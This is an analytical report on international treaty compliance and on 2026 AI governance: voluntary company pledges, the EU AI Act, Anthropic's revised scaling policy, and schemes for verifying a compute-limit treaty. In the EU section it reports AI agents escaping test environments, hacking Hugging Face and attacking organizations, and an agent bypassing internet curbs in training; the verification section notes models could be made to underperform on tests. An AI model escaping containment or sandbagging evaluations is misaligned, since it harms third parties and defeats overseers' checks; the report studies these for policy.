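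The Chinese government had no strategic reason to protect these companies, whereas the Soviet government ran its own biological weapons programme. Scientists abroad can also measure CFC-11 in the air without anyone's permission. Even so, they took about six years to find the problem, and they could not account for all the increase because monitoring stations do not cover the whole world.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

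The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted since 1970 with weaknesses closer to those of the failed arms treaties. It lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep nuclear weapons because they had tested them before 1967, and bans them for all other members. The five promise only to negotiate in good faith about disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three built the weapons. The treaty's withdrawal clause is almost the same as the ABM Treaty's, but requires three months' notice instead of six.

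Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that members without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make weapons. They have missed important violations. After the Gulf War of 1991, they learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting regularly. In 1997 the agency adopted stronger checks that give inspectors more access to places a government has not declared, but each government can decide whether to accept them.

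North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not accept inspections until 1992. The inspectors' samples soon suggested that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. When the International Atomic Energy Agency demanded access to two more sites, North Korea gave notice of withdrawal in March 1993. It suspended the withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect, and in 1994 agreed to freeze its reactors in exchange for fuel oil and new power reactors.

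That deal broke down after the United States accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly enriching uranium. In January 2003 North Korea announced that its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty would take effect the next day, arguing that it had already served the rest of its notice in 1993. The treaty's other members have never formally decided whether the withdrawal was valid. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006.

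Inspections exposed North Korea's cheating, which nothing in the Biological Weapons Convention could have done, but the other members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty could not make the country stop. North Korea first broke the rules and then used the withdrawal clause, so closing only one of these routes would probably not have been enough.

No other member left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the two decades after North Korea announced its withdrawal. North Korea's weapons most directly threatened South Korea and Japan, which both rely on American protection. In 2023, after South Korea's president had publicly raised the possibility of the country getting its own nuclear weapons, the United States promised closer consultation on nuclear planning, and South Korea reaffirmed its commitment to the treaty. The treaty may therefore owe part of its survival to American alliances, but not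 every member has that support. In June 2025, days after Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites, Iran's foreign ministry said that parliament was preparing a bill to leave the treaty.

Both surviving agreements share several weaknesses with the failures.

| Weakness | A failed agreement that had it | Montreal Protocol | Non-Proliferation Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy lawful exit | ABM Treaty: six months' notice | Yes: one year's notice, after the first few years | Yes: three months' notice |
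| Secret cheating | Biological Weapons Convention | Yes: companies making or using CFC-11 | Yes: Iraq and North Korea, among others |
| Unequal obligations | Kyoto Protocol and the naval treaties | Yes: later deadlines for developing countries | Yes: five members may keep their weapons |
| Important states outside | INF Treaty: China | No, once China and India had joined | Yes: India, Israel and Pakistan |

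These weaknesses are not enough to cause a collapse, since the surviving agreements had most of them too. A more promising explanation is that members of both could lose something they valued by cheating or leaving. Under the Montreal Protocol they could lose trade, and under the Non-Proliferation Treaty they could lose American protection or help with civilian nuclear power. Kyoto had no comparable penalty, and Russia had little to withhold when the United States left the ABM Treaty.

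### When good compliance proves little

Most members have kept both agreements, but a good record of compliance may only show that a treaty required little. In the early 1990s a group of scholars observed that states usually comply with treaties even though other states rarely punish violations. They argued that most violations come from vague rules, limited administrative capacity or events beyond a government's control, and that technical help, money and better information therefore work better than penalties.

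Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, call this group the managerial school and reply that states choose which treaties to make. They imagine a school board member who compares orchestras in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75%. She hears few mistakes in either and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier music. Governments may likewise avoid promises they could not keep without enforcement.

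Downs and colleagues illustrate this with two states that start with tariffs of 100%. If one state breaks an agreement to cut tariffs, the other punishes it by abandoning the agreement for a time. The threat of a two-period punishment is enough to sustain a 5% cut. As the cuts get deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating, so the punishment has to last longer. At their assumed interest rate of 5% a period, even permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. Perfect compliance with a 5% cut therefore isn't evidence that states would comply with a 50% cut.

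This objection applies to Kyoto's record of full compliance, which owed much to the Soviet economic collapse. It also applies in part to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, since most of its members had no serious plan to build nuclear weapons and three states that wanted them stayed out. But in 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and only nine have them today. Some of the credit belongs to the United States, which used South Korea's and Taiwan's dependence on its protection to press them to stop weapons work in the 1970s.

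The Montreal Protocol is harder to dismiss as shallow. Downs and colleagues suggest judging an agreement's depth against either the situation at signing or the previous trend, though they admit that both methods are crude. The protocol was deep by either method, since its members gave up CFCs almost entirely and world production had been growing beforehand. According to the American estimate of 1988, however, the United States had good reason to cut CFCs even without a treaty, so the protocol required less of it than the size of the cut suggests.

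The managerial school has answers to this criticism. The legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes, two of its leading members, argue that openness can deter cheating even without sanctions, because a government that expects others to notice a violation also expects to gain less from it. They add that punishment can be costly and may start a cycle of retaliation. The treatment of Russia under the Montreal Protocol partly supports them. When Russia missed the 1996 deadline for ending CFC production, other governments helped pay to close its factories, and production stopped in 2000. But the protocol's members also restricted Russia's CFC exports, so the case doesn't show that help alone would have worked.

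Schmidt's results also suggest that treaties do more than record what states were going to do anyway. When a state left a treaty, its former partners ratified fewer treaties with it, a sign that governments care whether others keep their commitments. This does not show that a treaty reduces pollution or weapons, which would require an estimate of what governments would have done without it.

### How far two survivors can be trusted

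The Montreal Protocol and the Non-Proliferation Treaty are famous partly because they lasted, so they are not a random sample of agreements. The sample is also small, with two survivors and six failures if the naval treaties count as one. If exactly two of these eight agreements share a feature that has no bearing on survival, the chance that those two are the survivors is 1 in 28, or about 4%. Someone who checked ten such features, unrelated to one another, would have about a 30% chance of finding at least one that appeared to explain survival.

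No feature in this comparison neatly separates the agreements that lasted from those that ended. The INF and New START treaties had inspections and still ended, while the Montreal Protocol has lasted without international inspectors. Trade restrictions and American alliances both discourage countries from leaving, but they are so different that someone would group them together only after seeing which agreements lasted. The agreements also address different problems. Companies could replace CFCs with other products, but governments that want nuclear weapons for their security can't easily find a substitute.

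The comparison also leaves out agreements that governments never made. Governments may abandon negotiations or refuse to sign when they expect a partner to cheat or withdraw. If so, comparing signed treaties understates both dangers, and neither the counts of exits nor a few case studies can show by how much.

A surviving agreement can also fail later. Someone making this comparison in 1985 would probably have counted the ABM Treaty as a survivor, since it had lasted 13 years, and might have counted the Biological Weapons Convention too, because the Soviet programme was still secret.

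## What agreements on AI exist, and which have already given way?

No treaty in force in December 2026 limits how capable an AI system anyone may build. Companies have made pledges, six of them have signed a voluntary accord with the White House, and the United States and China have agreed to talk. The European Union has a binding law, but it regulates how companies handle risk and does not limit how capable their systems may be. Members of the Montreal Protocol and the Non-Proliferation Treaty could lose something valuable by leaving, so the table lists what, if anything, a party would lose by leaving each arrangement.

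| Arrangement | Whom it covers | What it asks | Who checks | Cost of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first, voluntarily | Set risk thresholds and build nothing that can't be kept below them | Each company | Reputation |
| Evaluator pledges, September 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI, voluntarily | Let outside evaluators work inside the company | The evaluators | Reputation |
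| White House accord, 29 September 2026 | Six American companies, voluntarily | Internal controls, audits and board review | An auditor the company hires | Reputation, perhaps official goodwill |
| US–China dialogue, 25 September 2026 | Two governments, by political agreement | Exchange views and report incidents | Nobody | The other side's goodwill |
| EU rules on general-purpose models, enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Companies supplying such models in the EU, by law | Assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents | The European Commission | The European market |

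### Pledges that companies wrote for themselves

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which cover the most capable AI systems. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to publish a safety framework and to say what level of risk it would consider intolerable. If no safeguard could keep a model's risk below that level, the company would not develop or deploy it at all. More organizations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

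Each company chooses its own threshold, as countries choose their own targets under the Paris Agreement, and decides whether its models have crossed that threshold. The signatories may change their approach as the science develops, as long as they publish their reasons, so a company can loosen its framework and still comply.

At the Bletchley summit of 2023, four leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given the British AI Safety Institute the agreed access.

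Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the public conduct of 16 companies against a separate set of eight pledges made to the White House in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. They averaged 17% there, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

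The scores depend on what companies disclose, so a company that guarded its weights well but didn't say so would also get zero. Competitors reading the same public record can't tell secrecy from a broken promise, so the pledge gives them little reason to hold back.

The newest company pledges would place outside evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see things that a published framework leaves out. In an essay published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed this arrangement and committed Anthropic to it without waiting for others. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment, as the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). The evaluators would still be there at the company's invitation, and the pledges cover only two developers.

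### The White House accord

In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary system for government officials to examine frontier models before release. The accord he signed with six companies on 29 September, which he described as "self-policing", relies on the companies instead. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the accord as a single page with four layers of controls. Each company monitors its models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons and stops them from accessing systems they shouldn't. An internal team makes sure the controls work, an outside auditor checks them, and a committee of the board reviews the whole arrangement.

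Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed. The four layers cover how a company supervises its models but don't limit what it may build. The companies also choose and pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to keep them happy. Financial auditors face the same conflict, but they answer to regulators and can lose their licences.

The signatories met administration officials on 3 December to set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The board committees also "will aim" to meet by the January date. No deadline had passed when they met, so compliance could not yet be judged.

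The accord might become stronger. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported at the signing that the White House was considering giving it legal force. A new federal task force is also due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February. If the accord stays voluntary, a company that abandons it faces no stated penalty.

### Washington and Beijing agree to talk

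The United States and China announced their dialogue on 25 September 2026, during a visit by Xi Jinping to Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical. The two sides will exchange views on AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for telling each other about incidents. The White House text uses "super intelligence", the president's preferred term, while the Chinese text uses "AI".

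Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two countries to share good practice in testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). An officer who approves a computer's recommendation within seconds would still satisfy that promise.

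The summit produced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Days earlier, Washington had tightened its restrictions on the technology China can buy for AI, and Beijing had threatened countermeasures.

An incident channel might still prevent retaliation if an AI system in one country accidentally attacked computers in the other, because the first country could quickly explain what had happened. But a government that uses the channel admits that it or one of its companies lost control of something, so it has a reason to stay silent when it thinks nobody will find out. The dialogue doesn't restrain either country's AI development, and neither would lose much by ending it.

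### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act is the only arrangement here enforced by a regulator. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models (those that can do many different tasks), restrict their sale and fine their makers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Makers of the riskiest models must assess and reduce the risks, document their safety tests and report serious incidents.

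The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after gaining the power to do so, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The summer's incidents gave the office a harder case. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's Claude attacked three organizations during tests that were supposed to be simulated.

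The Commission asked both companies about the incidents in October and plans to open formal proceedings in December or January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, which relied on unnamed sources. The Commission itself says only that it is studying their replies, which arrived on 24 November (KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026)). The legal case is complicated because the act exempts some research before a product goes on sale, and these were internal tests. The Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of developing their models. It has not fined anyone yet.

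The EU can also make leaving expensive. The Kyoto Protocol could not, and Canada did better to leave it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company sells €20 billion a year worldwide, a fifth of it in Europe. The largest fine would be €600 million, while leaving the European market would cost the company €4 billion in sales every year, so it would do better to stay and pay.

Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American companies, so the proceedings could become part of a trade dispute. As with the postponed charge on ships' emissions, American pressure might keep the Commission from using a power it still has by law.

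### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It made a series of if-then promises, such as introducing stricter safeguards before going further if a model could help somebody make biological weapons. The policy grouped these promises into numbered AI Safety Levels. It defined the second and third in detail but left the fourth and beyond mostly undefined. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the key sentence, which required Anthropic to pause training temporarily "if our AI scaling outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures".

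The promise had some effect. Anthropic says the promise led staff to build better filters for dangerous requests, which the company began using in May 2025 along with its other third-level safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first version.

Anthropic also changed the promise as its models approached the point where it would apply. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define tests for each new level before its models reached the level below. On 14 May 2025 it removed protection against sophisticated insiders from the third level's security standard, in the same month that it activated that level. It said the dangers in question did not depend on such people stealing a model. Critics were already complaining of backsliding that month, for instance in the forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*.

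The larger change came on 24 February 2026, with version 3.0. Anthropic now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes this to a collective action problem, in which one developer pauses while others carry on with weak safeguards. The others would then set the pace, and the world might be less safe. The document adds that this situation "has not yet arisen".

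Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. The company had trouble telling whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which kept it from arguing that the risk was low but didn't prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that better models were out before the results. Governments had done less than the company had hoped. Some of the safeguards that higher levels would need, such as protecting a model against the best state hackers, might be impossible for one company. Anthropic says it could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but that would have defeated their purpose. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said in an interview with *TIME*, quoted by Futurism, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

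Under the new policy, Anthropic must delay its work in two situations, both involving a model that could dramatically speed up AI research. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, has its risks under control, and Anthropic's own safeguards are worse.

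In terms of Fearon's game between two states, Anthropic first promised to keep to the rules whatever the other side did, which meant accepting the heaviest loss if the other side broke them. It now promises to keep to them only when the other side does too, or when the other side is too far behind to take advantage. Many game theorists would call the new strategy more sensible. It also gives Anthropic more room to continue, because a single careless competitor close behind is enough to release it from any duty to delay.

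The two versions also treat missing evidence differently. The old policy required Anthropic to stop unless its safeguards were ready. The new one requires it to stop only if it knows enough about its competitors, so it may continue when it is uncertain. That uncertainty will be common because AI companies keep much of their work secret, and Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that in many cases it won't know enough.

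The Seoul clause against building a model whose risks can't be contained applies even if competitors are careless, so Anthropic's new policy fits it poorly. But Anthropic published its reasons for changing its approach, as the Seoul text requires. It arguably weakened an international commitment without leaving it or breaking its procedure.

Critics and defenders disagree mainly about how firm the original promise was. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund describe the old policy as containing a commitment to pause. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic was basically giving up hard commitments and would instead rely on arguments it found reasonable. The post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence by an Anthropic insider, replies that the company could always revise the policy. Earlier versions warned that the company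 might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

The defender is right about the text, but this defense concedes much of the critics' point. People trusted the promise because they expected the company to keep it even when that was hard. If the company could drop it whenever competitors made it hard to keep, the promise applied only when it was easy. The critics still need to explain what one company pausing alone would achieve, and Kaplan's doubt about that is reasonable. One answer is that a leading company that stopped and said why would give governments a strong reason to act. Nobody knows whether that would have worked, because Anthropic changed the policy before it faced the choice.

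How Anthropic can change the policy matters as much as what any one version says. The chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust set up to oversee the company's mission. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so it can change the policy without advance notice, whereas the ABM Treaty required six months' notice of withdrawal.

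Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In April it said it would also "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it did not commit to doing so. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* of July 2026 narrowed the definition of the most important threshold. If overall progress is merely steady, a model no longer meets the threshold, even if AI research would have been dramatically slower without the model.

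Some changes made the policy stricter. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, and the oversight trust can ask for an outside review of it. The company has more freedom to take risks than before, but outsiders will know more about them.

### Pausing without a treaty

OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some of their work in the summer of 2026, though no agreement required it. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic stopped outside cyber tests and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

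OpenAI stopped work again in September, after one of its AI agents got around its internet restrictions during training. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that the company had suspended all other work in which its most capable models used tools. OpenAI also shelved a model it had planned to release in October, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

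These pauses are evidence against the view that competition makes stopping impossible. But in each case the company was dealing with its own accident and had good reasons of its own to stop, including lawsuits, regulators and the chance of another attack. It also decided how long to pause. A pause of a few weeks after an accident doesn't show that a company would stop for a year to prevent harm to others while its competitors caught up.

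### Proposals for a binding limit

Anthropic says its industry recommendations would work best if third parties judged the safety of every frontier developer and governments coordinated their rules to avoid a race to the bottom. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Both companies signed the voluntary accord later that month.

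Rules of that kind would regulate how companies build frontier AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) goes much further. It is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that considers superintelligence likely to kill everyone. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would stop the development of more dangerous AI until that work could proceed safely, while people kept using existing systems.

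The draft would have parties ban AI training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations and supervise those above 10²². By common estimates, GPT-4, released in 2023, took about twenty times the upper limit to train. Parties would also ban research that makes AI systems more capable in dangerous ways or makes compliance harder to check, and would track the specialized chips that AI training needs.

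This would be a deep agreement, so the temptation to cheat or leave would be strong. Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will for it, and that better training methods could make its limits less effective. In a few years, the same amount of compute may produce a much more capable model.

### The case against limits

President Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen in November that the United States opposed global rules that could restrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The news agency Interfax-Ukraine reported that he called AI the biggest technological change since the Industrial Revolution, said Americans led it, and said he did not want to destroy its potential. He accepted that AI had some bad elements, which needed careful management. In September he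 had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

Xi urged the two countries to cooperate on safety and keep AI under human control. That is easier for China to say because it is behind and would gain from rules that slowed the leader. Nothing the two governments announced in Shenzhen would slow AI development in either country.

Some companies also doubt that the industry needs to slow down together. In September, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, implied as much and noted that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns, ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). On this view, companies already stop when they see a problem, and a general limit would also stop companies that had no problem.

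Opponents of a limit make a serious argument that it would certainly do some harm, such as delaying medical and scientific advances, to prevent another harm whose likelihood nobody can measure well. Anthropic's difficulty in saying whether its own models had crossed a threshold supports this argument. But the same difficulty makes it hard to show that a model is safe, and the company expected its tests to keep falling behind its models. If they do, waiting for clear evidence would mean waiting until the dangerous model existed.

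The argument about losing the American lead is weaker against an agreement than against a pause by the United States alone. A limit that China also kept would not give China the lead, so the objection depends on China cheating or refusing to join. The argument about lost benefits would still apply even if China kept every promise.

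## Could a state secretly break an AI agreement?

The fear that China would cheat on a joint limit applies equally to the United States and any other signatory. How seriously to take it depends on how much the parties could see of each other's work. No such limit exists yet, but researchers have designed checks for a future treaty, borrowing partly from nuclear inspections.

### What outsiders could see

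A treaty might limit the compute developers use to train a model, what the model can do, how widely people use it, or the research behind the next model.

| Limit on | Easier to see | Harder to see |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Large data centres, their power supply, chip production | Training spread over many small sites |
| Capabilities | What publicly available models can do | Models that a developer uses only internally |
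| Deployment | Products on sale | Copied model files running elsewhere |
| Research | Experiments that need many chips | New algorithms and small experiments |

Training the most capable models takes thousands of specialized chips running for months. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip designed for AI, draws about 130 megawatts, according to Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). Satellites can find a building site of that size, and the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor.

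Smaller sites stand out much less. A data centre with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and some 500 data centres worldwide already have a capacity of more than 10 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart expect that developers will be able to divide a large training run among such sites at a cost a government could afford. They therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for suspicious buildings.

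A limit on capabilities would address the danger more directly, but inspectors would need to know that they had the right model and that their tests revealed everything it could do. Scher and Thiergart think today's tests are too weak for this, partly because a developer could deliberately make a model perform badly.

Running a finished model usually takes far less compute than training it, and some small models run on a laptop. A trained model is also a file that people can copy, so a limit on deployment would have to account for every copy. One proposal is to keep the file inside the data centre where the model was trained. The security there would have to hold even against the government of the country where the data centre is located.

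Algorithmic research leaves the fewest traces. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that researchers still need compute to test their ideas and that few people can push the frontier forward, so inspectors could monitor both the compute and the experts. The paper also predicts that AI will automate much of this research, after which monitoring the experts would reveal less.

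### Four things to check

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organization RAND, assume that governments would first have to declare their large AI data centres and what they use them for. Inspectors would then need to establish four things:

1. The declared work is what the chips really did.
2. That work complies with the rules.
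3. The declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
4. No large undeclared data centres or collections of chips exist.

A government that wants to cheat will choose whichever breach is hardest to detect. Suppose inspectors have a 20% chance each month of noticing misuse of a declared data centre, and a 5% chance of noticing a hidden one. The government will use a hidden one, so better checks at the declared sites will make no difference.

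Baker and colleagues cover only work that uses thousands of chips for several months. They chose this limit partly to keep inspectors away from ordinary computers, and they admit that a frontier model might be dangerous even on a small scale.

### Six kinds of evidence

The RAND paper describes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four points. Scher and Thiergart rated many of the same methods, and the table matches each layer with the closest method they rated. A "high" rating means that they know of no major technical obstacle, and "medium" means that fewer than 200 experts could probably solve the remaining problems in a year. The times include putting the method into use.

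| Layer | Closest method rated by Scher and Thiergart | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Protected areas of a chip that run only approved code | Medium | 1–4 years |
| Devices on the network | Secure processors added to existing chips | Medium | 2–5 years |
| Power meters and other sensors | Sensors in data centres | High | 1–2 years |
| | Repeating part of the declared work | Medium | 1–5 years |
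| Whistleblower programmes | The same | High | Under 1 year |
| Interviews with staff | The same | High | Under 1 year |
| National intelligence | Satellites and human sources | High | Under 1 year |

Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of these ratings, which assume political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. The ratings measure how easily governments could set up a method, not how often it would detect cheating. Satellite imagery has a "high" rating, although it probably can't distinguish AI data centres from other data centres.

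Chips could keep digitally signed records of the code and data they process, so inspectors would not have to work this out from the outside. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced versions of the underlying technology. The UK's AI Security Institute has used some of it in a pilot with Anthropic to test models without exposing confidential data. But everyone in that pilot wanted it to work, and security would have to be much better than it is now to withstand a hostile government. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and its rival AMD's versions of the technology. Manufacturers usually can't repair a flaw in a finished chip, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Inspectors also couldn't use signed records to monitor chips they don't know exist.

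Devices on the network would record the data that passes between chips, and inspectors would compare it with the declared work. Owners could add some of these devices to existing equipment, but the most thorough versions require new networking hardware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record everything that enters and leaves a cluster even if neither side trusts the other's processors. The method yields raw evidence of how a declared cluster used its chips, but it is not designed to find undeclared clusters.

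Inspectors could use power meters and similar sensors to estimate how much work a data centre did in total. They would also repeat randomly chosen pieces of the declared work on computers that both sides trust, to check that the results match. If the declared work explains nearly all the activity, little undeclared work could have taken place. But if the estimate is accurate only to within 5%, a site with 100,000 chips could hide the work of 5,000. Two honest descriptions of the same training run can also differ, because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run that the owner declares as 10²⁵ operations but that took one and a half times as many. Building the trusted computers could take up to six years.

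Whistleblower programmes need no new technology. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors and Google's paper on Gemini lists 1,254, so a secret project of that size would depend on many people staying silent. If each person had a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting it in any month, the monthly chance that someone would report it would be about 26% with 300 people and 3% with 30. Biopreparat limited this risk by officially telling only a few of its staff what the work was for. If AI takes over more of the research, future projects may need fewer people.

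Inspectors could interview employees and look for inconsistencies between their accounts. This would catch people who were careless or badly briefed, but a small group that had agreed on a story might deceive the inspectors. Baker and colleagues advise against developing better lie detectors because governments could abuse them. Scher and Thiergart suggest holding the interviews in neutral places and guaranteeing the employees' safety.

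National intelligence agencies already act without the other country's permission. They can track equipment purchases, intercept messages and recruit insiders, but they often can't show their evidence, as in the dispute over Russia's INF missile. Countries with weaker agencies would have to rely on a stronger power whose interests happened to match theirs.

Hidden chips are the hardest part of the problem, because several of the technical methods start from a list of known chips. Inspectors could make the list more complete by tracking samples of chips from the factory until they are destroyed. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a method in which trusted servers measure how long a chip takes to answer a signal. A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, since no signal travels faster than light. Governments do not yet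 use this method to enforce export controls, and the paper suggests they could test it for that purpose before relying on it in a treaty. Scher and Thiergart warn that someone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

There are many proposed ways to check whether states are complying with an AI agreement. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight detailed proposals for such agreements and counts up to a hundred measures in one of them. There is much less evidence that the technical measures would work against a government trying to defeat them. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that many had yet to be built or tested under attack, and that people could probably get around the chip and sensor layers until more research was done.

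### Would anyone notice in time?

If a breach has a chance p of being discovered each month, it stays secret for n months with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At 5% a month, the probability that it stays secret for a year is 0.95¹², or about 0.54, and the average time to discovery is 20 months. At 20% a month, the probability is about 0.07 and the average is five months.

Nobody has measured the monthly chance of detecting a breach of an AI agreement, and 5% may be optimistic, because some past breaches lasted for years. The Soviet biological programme had been breaking the convention for over 14 years when Pasechnik defected. Scientists took about six years to notice the illegal CFC-11 emissions, and at 5% a month only one breach in 40 would stay secret that long. But long breaches are also the ones that become famous, so these cases may not be typical. American satellites found the Krasnoyarsk radar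 before the Soviet Union had finished building it.

Several checks together are more likely to detect a secret violation than one. If three independent checks each have a 5% chance of detecting it in a given month, their combined chance is about 14%. The gain is smaller if the checks tend to miss the same violations, as whistleblower programmes and interviews would if a small, loyal team did the work.

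Whether any of these rates is high enough depends on the breakout time. In Fearon's first example, a detection lag of nearly seven years was tolerable because each year of cheating brought the same gain. With AI, a few months of cheating could matter more than the following years if they gave the cheater a lead that the other side couldn't close.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and one that is six months behind. At first the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. But both countries' compute keeps growing during the pause, so the same work would take 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. The table combines these times with the two rates of discovery.

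| Secret work begins | Months needed to catch up | Chance of discovery in time, at 5% a month | At 20% a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start of the pause | 12 | 46% | 93% |
| After one year | 8.6 | 36% | 85% |
| After two years | 5.7 | 26% | 72% |

In Gan's example, a roughly 32% chance of timely detection is enough to deter cheating. Each country values a kept agreement at 2.5, a successful breach at 3.2, and a race at 1. A cheat gains 0.7 if nobody notices in time and loses 1.5 if the other side finds out and starts racing too, so the break-even chance of detection is 0.7 / 2.2, or about 32%. A monthly detection rate of 5% would deter the follower at the start and after one year, but not after two.

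That assumes the leader responds instantly. If it needs two months to restart its own programme and has a 5% chance of detecting the breach each month, its chance of discovering the breach in time falls to 40% at the start, 29% after one year and 17% after two. Deterrence therefore fails within the first year.

Deterring cheating also takes a lower chance of detection than keeping the world safe does. At Gan's threshold, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three. To cut that to one in ten, the monthly chance of discovery would have to be about 17% at the start of the pause and 33% two years later.

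Gan's numbers are all illustrative, and his payoffs are not based on evidence. In his scenario, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the paused leader, but the leader then restarts and still reaches the most advanced stage of AI first. Cheating benefits the follower only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example because the follower can use it against its rival immediately.

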